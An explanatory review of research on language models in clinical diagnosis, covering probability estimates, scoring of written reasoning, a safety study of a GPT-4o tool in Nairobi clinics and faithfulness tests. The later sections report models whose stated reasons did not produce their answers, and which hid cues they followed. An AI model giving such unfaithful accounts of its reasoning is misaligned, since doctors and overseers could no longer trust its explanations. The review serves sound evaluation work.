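Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses Before and After Testing*, tested GPT-4's own probabilities. They used five cases from a survey by Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. In that survey, 553 practitioners (290 doctors in training, 202 fully qualified physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants) estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel set the reference ranges from published research. Rodman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same cases 100 times each, with a prompt that made it give specific numbers.

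Four cases describe patients:

- A 35-year-old smoker has a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds, and may have pneumonia. The test is a chest X-ray.
- A 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors has a mammogram.
- A 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal ECG and no risk factors has an exercise stress test for cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle).
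- A 65-year-old man has foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The test is a urine culture.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) later gave the same cases to o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The table shows median estimates in per cent, with the average error in brackets, measured in percentage points from the middle of the reference range. The o1-preview figures come from the study's 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*.

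| Case | Reference | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42 | 80 (47.3) | 72 (39.5) | 70 (31.6) |
| After positive | 46–65 | 95 (38.4) | 95 (38.5) | 95 (37.5) |
| After negative | 10–19 | 50 (39.5) | 25 (10.7) | 29 (14.8) |
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3 | 5 (8.3) | 1.4 (1.2) | 0.3 (0.2) |
| After positive | 3–9 | 50 (47.5) | 7.8 (4.4) | 2.8 (3.5) |
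| After negative | under 0.05 | 5 (11.2) | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before test | 1–4.4 | 10 (11.8) | 2.5 (1.3) | 5 (2.4) |
| After positive | 2–11 | 70 (56.2) | 69 (56.5) | 11 (5.7) |
| After negative | 0.4–2.5 | 5 (8.6) | 5 (4.0) | 2 (1.0) |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1 | 20 (32.2) | 26 (26.2) | 15 (13.8) |
| After positive | 0–8.3 | 80 (62.2) | 90 (87.8) | 90 (78.2) |
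| After negative | 0–0.1 | 5 (11.8) | 5 (7.3) | 1 (1.8) |

GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the practitioners before testing and after every negative result. Rodman and colleagues attribute this mainly to its answers varying less. In the urinary case, GPT-4's median estimate before the test was further from the truth than the practitioners' median, but its average error was smaller. The middle half of its answers ran from 20% to 30%, while the practitioners' ran from 10% to 50%, and the high guesses raised their average error. Because 100 runs of one model are bound to vary less than 553 different people, part of GPT-4's advantage comes from consistency rather than better judgement.

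After positive results, GPT-4 did better than the practitioners in two of the five cases, about as well in two and worse in one. Rodman and colleagues could not explain why it did less well here, but the likelihood ratios may explain it. Morgan and colleagues had calculated the ratio implied by each practitioner's estimates. The last two columns below apply the same formula to the models' medians.

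| Test result | Published evidence | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, positive | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Chest X-ray, negative | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Mammogram, positive | 13–33 | 44 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Mammogram, negative | 0.05–0.24 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| Stress test, positive | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
| Stress test, negative | 0.51–0.56 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
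| Urine culture, positive | 9 | 9 | 26 | 51 |
| Urine culture, negative | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

GPT-4 gave positive results too much weight for three of the four tests. In the pneumonia case, it started with too high a probability and then reacted too strongly to either X-ray result. These errors added up after a positive X-ray and partly cancelled out after a negative one. Starting from GPT-4's 72%, the published likelihood ratio for a negative X-ray would have given 46%, which is further from the reference range than GPT-4's answer of 25%. Errors also cancelled out after a positive mammogram, where GPT-4 gave a good answer because it started too high and updated too little.

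For the stress test, GPT-4's median estimate of the probability of disease was 2.5% before the test and 5% after a negative result, although a negative result should lower the probability. If every run produced both estimates, at least some runs must have raised the probability after a negative result.

In the urinary case, the wording of the question misled GPT-4. The question was about a urinary tract infection, but the man had asymptomatic bacteriuria, meaning bacteria in the urine without symptoms of infection. A positive culture confirms the bacteria but does not show that they are making him ill. Some practitioners recognised this, and a quarter of all practitioners put the probability of infection at 30% or less after a positive culture. The middle half of GPT-4's answers ran from 90% to 95%, which might be reasonable for the presence of bacteria rather than for infection.

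The fifth case requires only arithmetic. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive, and so do about 50 who are not, so a person who tests positive has a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of having the disease. The practitioners' median answer was 95%. GPT-4 was almost always right, with an average error of 0.04 points. This is a version of a well-known teaching problem, so GPT-4 may have learned the solution from its training data. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4 had trouble choosing the inputs for the patient cases rather than applying Bayes' rule.

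o1-preview had a smaller average error than GPT-4 on ten of the 12 estimates in the table. The largest improvement was after a positive stress test, where its implied ratio matched the evidence. But it made the same mistake about the urine culture and still greatly overestimated pneumonia. Brodeur and colleagues describe its overall advantage as modest. The survey had been public since 2021, so either model could have seen the reference answers in training.

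### Next-word probability is not pre-test probability

A language model also computes a probability for each possible next token, which might be used as the probability of a disease. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that studied surgical complications, tested this on the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians had identified sepsis in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%.

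The team turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. In one method, they asked whether the patient had the disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and converted the model's raw scores z for the two letters into a probability:

p(yes) = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B))

In another, they asked the model how likely the disease was and used the percentage it wrote. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, on the original numbers.

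They first measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing would score 50%. The next-token method averaged 49.9% and the written percentages averaged 50.9%, so neither was measurably better than guessing. XGBoost did better on all three diseases.

They also measured calibration, or whether a disease is present in about 30% of the patients to whom a model gives 30%. Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into groups and averages the gaps:

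error = Σ (patients in group / all patients) × |share with the disease − average predicted probability|

The next-token probabilities fell between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient and disease. For sepsis, the calibration error was 0.07 with either model, better than XGBoost's 0.09, because a third happens to be fairly close to 43%. For heart failure, the error was 0.21 with Mistral and 0.25 with Llama. A method can therefore have a low calibration error even if it cannot tell patients apart.

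Llama's written percentages for heart failure had an error of 0.77, which means it gave very high probabilities to patients who mostly did not have the disease. Adding the patient's sex to the text reduced the error to 0.01. One extra word should not change the error that much, so neither figure can be used to reliably predict the error for a different prompt.

A next-token probability measures how likely a word is to continue the text, so it depends on phrasing and on what people usually write, as well as on medicine. However, the study used long lists of measurements and did not test GPT-4, so it does not show that stronger models would do as badly as the ones it tested.

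Next-token probabilities are more useful for judging whether an examination answer is right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared them with the confidence that models expressed in words on 2,487 MedQA questions, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with expressed confidence, and weaker models were more overconfident. However, the probability that a model has picked the one correct option in an examination question is different from the probability that a patient has a disease.

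### Probabilities from newer models

A model may state one probability and act on another. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a disease. In a separate session, they asked the same model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability summarises everything the model uses to judge whether a patient is ill, then among patients given the same probability, the model's decision should not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% probability but diagnoses the disease only in the first. If a larger share of the first group turns out to be ill, the model used information that its stated probability did not reflect.

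The team found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and diagnostic task. The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. It was usually small in the stronger models. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15.2% for Llama.

The models' probabilities were also inconsistent with each other. If half of a group smokes and a model gives smokers a 30% probability and non-smokers 10%, it should give 20% to someone whose smoking status is not given. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical program trained on the same kind of data. Models that did well on the decision test did not always do well on this one.

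Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the risk of pulmonary embolism, usually a blood clot in the lung. The revised Geneva score adds points for eight findings and classifies the risk as low (0–3), intermediate (4–10) or high (11 or more). The woman in the Stanford example gets one point for her age, two for her surgery and five for her pulse. Her total of eight puts her at intermediate risk of pulmonary embolism, but the Bayesian rationale gives no probability for that diagnosis.

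Claude reproduced the score's points exactly in all 20 attempts, without being told the score's name. But when Heston and Hwang asked it to classify all 384 possible patients, it agreed with the score only 41.7% of the time when the prompt listed every finding as present or absent. Agreement rose to 62.6% when the prompt listed only the findings that were present and added that the rest were absent. With the first wording, Claude put 24.2% of the high-risk patients in the low-risk group, compared with 1.4% with the second. A doctor would not expect a patient's risk to depend on how the same findings were worded. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, Claude also put about a quarter of patients in a different category. The patients were simulated, so the study measured agreement with the score rather than diagnostic accuracy.

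Some changes in the prompt should affect the starting probability. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance in radiological diagnosis* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same 322 *Radiology* quiz cases that Sonoda and colleagues had used. When the prompt gave no context, Claude's three suggested diagnoses included the right one in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt explained that quiz cases favour rare diseases, and fell to 59.9% when it described the setting as a primary care clinic. For example, Claude identified a rare glomus tumour of the breast without context but suggested more common conditions in the clinic version. The model adjusted in a sensible direction, but it gave no probabilities, so the study can't show whether it adjusted by the right amount.

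*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction* of a complication after brain haemorrhage compared a model's risk estimates with what happened to patients.

In this 2026 study, the model gave falsely low risk estimates less often than intensive care specialists did, but only because it rarely rated patients as low-risk, even those who never developed the complication.

### Using a stated probability at the bedside

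A probability such as 60% may reflect real ambiguity in the case or the model's inability to assess it reliably. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these call for different responses. The doctor should order more tests if several diseases fit the symptoms, but set the model's estimate aside if the patient is unlike those it can handle. She cannot tell from the percentage alone which situation she is in.

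A precise-looking figure can be a rough estimate. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence in their answers mostly fell between 80% and 100% and was usually a multiple of five.

The intermediate numbers are more useful to a doctor than the final one, because she can replace those that are wrong. In the chest pain case, GPT-4's starting probability of 2.5% was within the reference range. Combining it with the published likelihood ratio for a positive stress test gives 5% to 6%, also within the range, instead of GPT-4's 69%. In the urinary case, the same correction would not be enough, because GPT-4's starting probability of 26% combined with the published ratio of 9 still gives about 76%. The doctor would first have to notice that a man without symptoms was unlikely to have an infection.

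## How physicians score the quality of written reasoning

Physicians who use R-IDEA, a 10-point scale, give points for what a rationale contains, whereas the Stanford reviewers counted errors. Schaye, Miller and colleagues designed the scale to give doctors in training feedback on their hospital admission notes, and described it in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (2021). The letters IDEA stand for the four parts of the score, and the R stands for "revised" because an older version lacked detailed scoring rules.

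An invented rationale for the 80-year-old woman with fat embolism serves as an example: "An 80-year-old woman developed acute respiratory failure within a day of surgery for a broken hip. The most likely cause is a blood clot in the lung, because her pulse is 135 and her oxygen saturation is 81%. Fat embolism is less likely."

| Part | Points | How raters award them | Score here |
|---|---|---|---|
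| Interpretive summary (I) | 0–4 | One each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and medical terms that sum up the problem | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis (D) | 0–2 | One for a vague list or one that is only implicitly ranked, two for named diagnoses in an explicit order | 2 |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis (E) | 0–2 | One for a single objective finding, two for two or more | 2 |
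| Alternatives explained (A) | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative | 0 |

The note scores 8, although its diagnosis is wrong and its rationale ignores the petechiae. If the writer added that fat embolism is less likely "because she has no rash and no fever", a rater who saw only the note could award the last two points for a perfect score, even though the patient has both.

R-IDEA's designers had no access to the patients' full charts, so they judged whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether it was accurate. They expected a supervisor who knows the patient to assess both. R-IDEA therefore measures how well reasoning is documented. Raters deduct nothing for a false statement or a wrong diagnosis and add nothing for a third or fourth relevant finding. The score also can't show whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

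Schaye and colleagues scored 252 real notes by 30 trainees, and the average was 5.75. The trainees did well on the summary (3.37 out of 4) and badly on explaining alternative diagnoses (0.49 out of 2). The team set the threshold for high quality at 6, based on the trainees' scores and four physicians' views of an acceptable pass mark and failure rate. Only 53% of the notes reached it.

Points for explaining an alternative diagnosis are weaker evidence of careful thinking when they go to a language model than when they go to a busy trainee. A trainee who takes the time to write the explanation has probably thought about it, while a model can easily produce the same sentence.

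### GPT-4 against 39 doctors

Stephanie Cabral, Adam Rodman and colleagues used R-IDEA to compare GPT-4 with doctors in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024). The 20 simulated cases covered common problems such as headache, cough and chest pain. According to *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), an account by their hospital, BIDMC, each case had four stages. The first gave the patient's complaint and vital signs, and later ones added further symptoms, physical examination findings and test results.

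Twenty-one attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) and 18 residents (doctors in training) each worked through one case. GPT-4 worked through all 20 cases with identical instructions. The table combines figures from Healio's *Q&A* (2024), an interview with Rodman, and MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*.

| | GPT-4 | Attending physicians | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
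| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Middle half of scores | 9–10 | 6–10 | 4–9 |
| Estimated probability of scoring 8–10 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.98–1 | 0.51–1 | 0.23–0.90 |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-4 scored highest and also made the most errors, which is possible because raters do not subtract points for errors. GPT-4 could cite two correct findings for its main diagnosis and two for an alternative, add a false statement, and still earn full marks for both diagnoses. A short, cautious note gives raters less to reward but also contains fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why residents scored lowest and made the fewest errors.

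Rodman told Healio that GPT-4 almost always picked out the relevant findings but tended to be unfocused and was sometimes too general. He described its errors as minor and said that counting some of them was close to nitpicking. Diagnostic accuracy was similar in all three groups, so GPT-4's advantage was in how it presented a case.

The error rates match 11 faulty responses out of 80 for GPT-4, 10 of 80 for the attending physicians and 2 of 72 for the residents (18 residents with four stages each). The one-response difference between GPT-4 and the attending physicians could easily be due to chance. The difference between GPT-4 and the residents is larger, with a p-value of roughly 0.02 if the responses are independent. But each doctor wrote four responses to the same case, and a misunderstanding at the first stage could carry over to the others, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value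 suggests.

### When almost every score is perfect

Brodeur and colleagues gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview, the 2024 reasoning model they also tested on probabilities, and 78 of its 80 responses received a perfect score. From the earlier study, they report perfect scores for 47 of 80 responses from GPT-4, 28 of 80 from attending physicians and 16 of 80 from residents. The residents probably gave 72 responses rather than 80, since the accompanying chart contains 312 scores instead of 320. That would raise their share of perfect scores from 20% to 22%.

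Two features of the design favoured o1-preview. The prompt asked for a summary of the problem, a ranked differential diagnosis and a justification, which nearly match the scale's headings. The two physicians who graded o1-preview graded only its responses, so if they were more lenient than the graders in the earlier study, that leniency would explain some of the gap.

o1-preview received perfect R-IDEA scores on 78 of 80 responses, so the scale can no longer distinguish it from a better model. A later model that scored 10 on all 80 would beat o1-preview on two and tie on the rest. McNemar's test ignores ties, and the probability that both remaining responses would favor the same model by chance is 2 × (1/2)², or 0.5. No improvement could therefore reach statistical significance on these cases. GPT-4's median score was already 10, so the scale had little room to measure improvement even in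 2024.

A perfect score can also hide differences that matter to patients. Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each response listed at the first stage of a case. The median for o1-preview was 92%, but the middle half of its results ranged from 62% to 100%. o1-preview did not do significantly better than GPT-4 or either group of doctors on this measure, despite the large gap in R-IDEA scores.

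The team also used grading schemes written for particular cases. In one set of six diagnostic cases, graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for the final diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Such a scheme checks content, because a finding earns points only if it bears on that patient's diagnosis. The median score was 97% for o1-preview, 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for doctors using their usual resources. The estimated difference between the two models was 4.4 points, with an interval from −19.0 to +27.7, so this test did not show a clear difference between them either.

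On five cases about treatment and other next steps, o1-preview scored 86%, GPT-4 42% and doctors with their usual resources 34%. Experts helped write the scoring rules, which awarded points for specific decisions.

The most realistic experiment used the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At the first assessment, o1, the full version of the model, listed the right diagnosis or something very close in 65.8% of 79 cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two attending physicians. The version of the study published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 cases, and a summary by epocrates gives the figures as 67.1% for o1 and 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. To hide who had written each answer, the researchers reduced each one to a list of up to five diseases. The graders saw no explanations, so the scores don't measure the quality of written reasoning.

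The preprint's title called the model's performance "superhuman", but the journal version dropped the word. Several scientists commented on the article in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London thought that models had saturated these benchmarks and that researchers should now ask whether a model helps a clinician make better decisions. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey said that the benchmarks can measure the quality of reasoning but not the safety of a system. R-IDEA is an imperfect measure even of reasoning quality, since a rater can give full marks to unsound reasoning.

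*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the article and posted by allenlimd, argues that the gap between the model and doctors on the treatment cases cannot be clearly attributed to the model's superiority. The concern is reasonable, because a checklist favours longer answers, and a doctor may leave out a step that seems too obvious to mention. The letter also quotes the article's concession that existing benchmarks may "overstate the performance of AI models" compared with the messy data of ordinary clinical work. There appears to be no published reply to the letter.

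### High scores from too little evidence

R-IDEA raters grade a finished note, so the scale was not designed to detect a failure to ask for the right test. Braitsch and colleagues still used it in their July 2026 study of blood cancers, in which models had to request test results. They had an adapted version of the scale applied to the reasoning texts, or "thinking traces", from 17 models, and they also searched these texts for errors.

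The average score was 8.22, and 91.1% of the traces reached the threshold of 6. Yet accuracy across all 32 models in the study averaged only 56.3%, with diagnoses, lists of alternatives and treatment plans weighted equally.

The clearest mismatch was in the differential diagnosis. The traces earned 89.0% of the R-IDEA points for this part, which mainly requires a ranked list, but the models' lists scored an average of 43.6% when the researchers compared them with specialists' lists. The second figure covers all 32 models, and specialists can disagree about which alternatives belong on a list, but neither point is likely to explain the gap.

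Models with higher R-IDEA scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56, so the paper's abstract goes too far in describing the scores as "decorrelated from accuracy". With only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the relation could be weak or fairly strong. Because the correlation is between model averages, it suggests that a model with a higher average score is a better choice, but a doctor can't infer from a score of 10 on a single rationale that the diagnosis is more likely to be right. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, for example, averaged 8.90 for its reasoning and 56.4% for accuracy.

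The amount of information a model gathered was more closely related to its accuracy (0.69). In the first round, models made an average of 7.5 requests and obtained 57% of the available results. In the last round, they made only 1.8 requests, obtained less than half that share, and often left out the genetic tests that determine treatment. Most models' R-IDEA scores rose slightly between those rounds, even though their explanations were based on less of the evidence.

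Early diagnoses were also hard to correct. Of the 323 that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, only 111 were fully correct by the last. Of the 307 that started out correct, 156 did not stay fully correct. Most of those 156 became incomplete rather than wrong, because the last round required more detail.

### Comparing explanations with an expert's

Another way to grade a rationale is to list the reasons an expert would give and check how many the model found. Zhou, Lin and colleagues built a dataset for this in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (2025), using 570 short case descriptions from medical books and MedQA. Two physicians wrote the possible diagnoses and the evidence for each, and a third settled disagreements. The average case has 4.6 diagnoses, with about three pieces of evidence for each.

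They used it to test a method called Dual-Inf. One copy of the model proposes diagnoses from the patient's symptoms. A second works backward, listing the typical symptoms of each diagnosis. A third compares these with the patient's record and removes diagnoses that fit poorly. The first copy then tries again, up to five times. For the woman with fat embolism, the second copy should list petechiae as a possible symptom, and the third could then detect if the first explanation had left them out.

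GPT-4o compared the explanations with the physicians'. GPT-4's explanations scored about 0.29 for matching the physicians' reasons with an ordinary chain of thought, 0.33 when it combined several chains and 0.45 with Dual-Inf. Dual-Inf also scored higher than the combined chains (0.345 against 0.258) on automatic measures of text similarity, such as BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. These measures are a poor check of medical accuracy because they can rate "she has petechiae" and "she has no petechiae" as very similar.

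Clinicians rated explanations of 100 cases for correctness, completeness and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Most correctness ratings were 3 or 4 for Dual-Inf and 2 or 3 for the combined chains. Dual-Inf received a 4 for completeness in 21 cases, compared with three cases for the combined chains.

Missing evidence was the most common problem. In 100 cases with imperfect output, the combined chains left out at least two pieces of evidence in 89 and made a factual error in 17. With Dual-Inf, the figures were about 76 and 8. An R-IDEA rater would not penalize many of these omissions, because two findings are enough for full marks. But a strict comparison with a reference explanation would give a model no credit for a valid reason that the experts did not think of.

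### Ratings of advice in Kenyan clinics

Real patients' notes are less tidy than teaching cases and often have no agreed answer for comparison. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied a GPT-4o tool in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinicians, most of whom were not physicians, could press a button to send a patient's notes to GPT-4o and receive comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Kenyan physicians rated 1,469 of these responses from July to September 2024. They answered separate questions about reasoning, accuracy, guidelines and harm rather than giving one total score.

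The physicians judged the differential reasoning strong in 83% of responses, incomplete in 15% and seriously deficient in 1.6%. One seriously deficient response did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with lower right abdominal pain. They found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of responses. GPT-4o interpreted "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, an error that a rater unfamiliar with the altitude might have missed, because 95% is normal in Nairobi, at about 1,800 metres.

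The physicians judged reasoning and safety in separate questions, and their answers suggest that a good rating for reasoning is weak evidence that a response is safe. They considered 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, mostly because of unsuitable medicines or a missing diagnosis, but rated the diagnostic reasoning as seriously deficient or irrelevant in only 26. At least 89 of the potentially harmful responses therefore had reasoning that was strong or only incomplete. Only 14 responses conflicted with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones did not.

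Clinicians' final notes fully or partly reflected the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). The tool led them to reduce a risk in only 118 of the 547 cases where their own first notes had raised a safety concern (22%). This comparison probably exaggerates how readily they followed bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious concerns, GPT-4o had often failed to flag a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so a clinician could count as following the advice just by leaving the plan unchanged. Follow-up records showed no patient harmed as a result.

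The count of harmful responses also depended on who was rating. One physician reported ten of the 37 major safety concerns. Each rater assessed between 60 and 120 cases, so this physician reported major concerns in at least 8% of cases, compared with about 2% for the other raters combined. All the raters had attended a half-day workshop and passed a test on 30 practice cases, but they could pass with up to half of their answers one step away from the agreed ones. A second physician independently rated a tenth of the cases, which helps measure differences between raters but does not remove them from the rest.

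### Do raters agree, and can models replace them?

Raters generally agreed more when they looked for listed features than when they judged medical content. The first three rows below give the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give each note the same score and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. The other rows give Cohen's kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count for more. The two measures are not directly comparable. The 2025 figures come from *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025), in which doctors scored trainees' notes on parts of R-IDEA.

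| Study | What raters graded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Schaye and colleagues, 2021 | Total R-IDEA score, 50 notes | 0.84 |
| Schaye and colleagues, 2025 | Differential diagnosis, 76 notes | 0.83 |
| | Explanations, same notes | 0.77 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | R-IDEA, 80 responses | 0.89 |
| | Treatment decisions, 5 cases | 0.71 |
| | Lists of diagnoses, 143 cases | 0.66 |
| | Diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | 0.42 |
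| | Choice of next test, 132 cases | 0.28 |

Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every answer gets the same mark. The raters gave the same mark for the next test in 86% of cases, but kappa was only 0.28 because most answers got the top mark and the raters would often have agreed by chance. The 0.89 for R-IDEA is also hard to interpret, though less obviously. Since 78 of the 80 responses ended up with a 10, it depends almost entirely on how the raters scored a few imperfect ones.

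Doctors' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as graders. Braitsch and colleagues used five copies of GPT-5 Mini to mark diagnoses and treatment plans against a key, and compared the marks with a haematologist's on 1,007 items. Kappa was 0.80, and the model was somewhat stricter than the haematologist. That result doesn't cover the R-IDEA scores for reasoning, which came from Claude Opus 4.6. The paper gives no figure for that model's agreement with the researcher who checked a sample. Claude models also ranked first and third. They may have deserved those places, but without doctors' scores for the same traces, nobody can rule out that the grader gave higher scores to reasoning that resembled its own.

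In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o and the clinicians both rated Dual-Inf above the combined chains. This agreement supports using a model to compare two methods over many cases, though the model could still misjudge many individual explanations.

Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues tested automatic grading on real hospital notes most directly, by training small language models on notes that doctors had scored. Given one note with the top score for its differential diagnosis and one with a lower score, the best model at New York University ranked them correctly 89% of the time. It was nearly as good at recognising notes that scored 0 (87%), but much less reliable for notes in between.

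Early experiments also suggested that the available models would struggle to tell the explanation of the main diagnosis from that of an alternative, so the team merged these two parts of R-IDEA. Even then, the models could only identify notes with the full two points for explanation, so the automatic grader would treat a trainee who gave some evidence for a diagnosis the same as one who gave none. In the most recent set of New York notes, 48% had one point and 12% had none.

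## Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Physicians can give a rationale a top score even when its stated reasons played no part in the diagnosis. Researchers check for this with perturbation tests, in which they change something and ask the model again. If GPT-4 writes that petechiae led it to diagnose fat embolism, then the petechiae should affect its answer. These tests take three main forms, illustrated here with the case of the 80-year-old woman who broke her hip.

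| Change | In the woman's case | What a faithful rationale predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a cited finding from the question | Delete the petechiae | The answer changes, if the finding was decisive |
| Edit the rationale | Make it argue for a blood clot in the lung, then let the model finish | The answer follows the edited text |
| Plant a hint | Add "The surgeon thinks this is a clot" | If the answer changes to a clot, the rationale mentions the surgeon |

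The methods come from general research on language models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, for example by putting the right answer in the same position in every worked example. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with meaningless filler. They found that models relied on their written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

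The later medical studies tested newer commercial models or much smaller open ones instead of GPT-4, and their perturbation tests used multiple-choice questions. The studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about the Stanford rationales.

### Removing a cited finding

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to list up to five reasons for its answer and quote the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer.

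Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence that many of the reasons were post-hoc rationalisations. They also say that removals helped the models more often than they harmed them, but their figures show the opposite. For GPT-5, a removal turned a right answer wrong 5% of the time and a wrong answer right 31% of the time. Because GPT-5 had 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones, it lost the equivalent of 4.6 right answers and gained 2.5. The same calculation for Claude gives a net loss of about 7.5 points, which is close to the eight-point drop in the paper's results table but not to the one-point drop in its text.

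More seriously, a sound reasoner would also often keep its answer when one finding is removed. Suppose two diseases start out equally likely, and four findings each favour the first disease by a factor of ten. Together they make the odds 10,000 to 1, and removing any one still leaves 1,000 to 1. A doctor who weighed every finding exactly as she described would therefore never change her answer, and the test would classify all four of her reasons as irrelevant.

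Examination questions contain a lot of this redundancy. One of the 100 questions describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and white blood cells full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. When the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the silver hair would distinguish the right answer from the other four options.

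Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the reasons mattered. Removing several together would be a better test. If GPT-5 still chose Chediak-Higashi syndrome without the passages on the infections, the hair and the blood cells, its stated reasons could not have led it to that diagnosis.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, by Bolla and colleagues, applies a similar test to six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model MedGemma, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept's explicit mention from the question and asked again. The score for a question is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer:

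causal faithfulness score = concepts whose removal changed the answer / concepts cited

The paper puts this share at 23.3% overall. The score is hard to interpret, as the paper's worked example shows. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked which further finding was most likely, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the face, heart and parathyroid glands.

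| Concept GPT-4o-mini cited | Answer after removal | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | Cited but unused |
| Heart defect | Changed to a sign of blocked bowel | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Cited but unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Causal |

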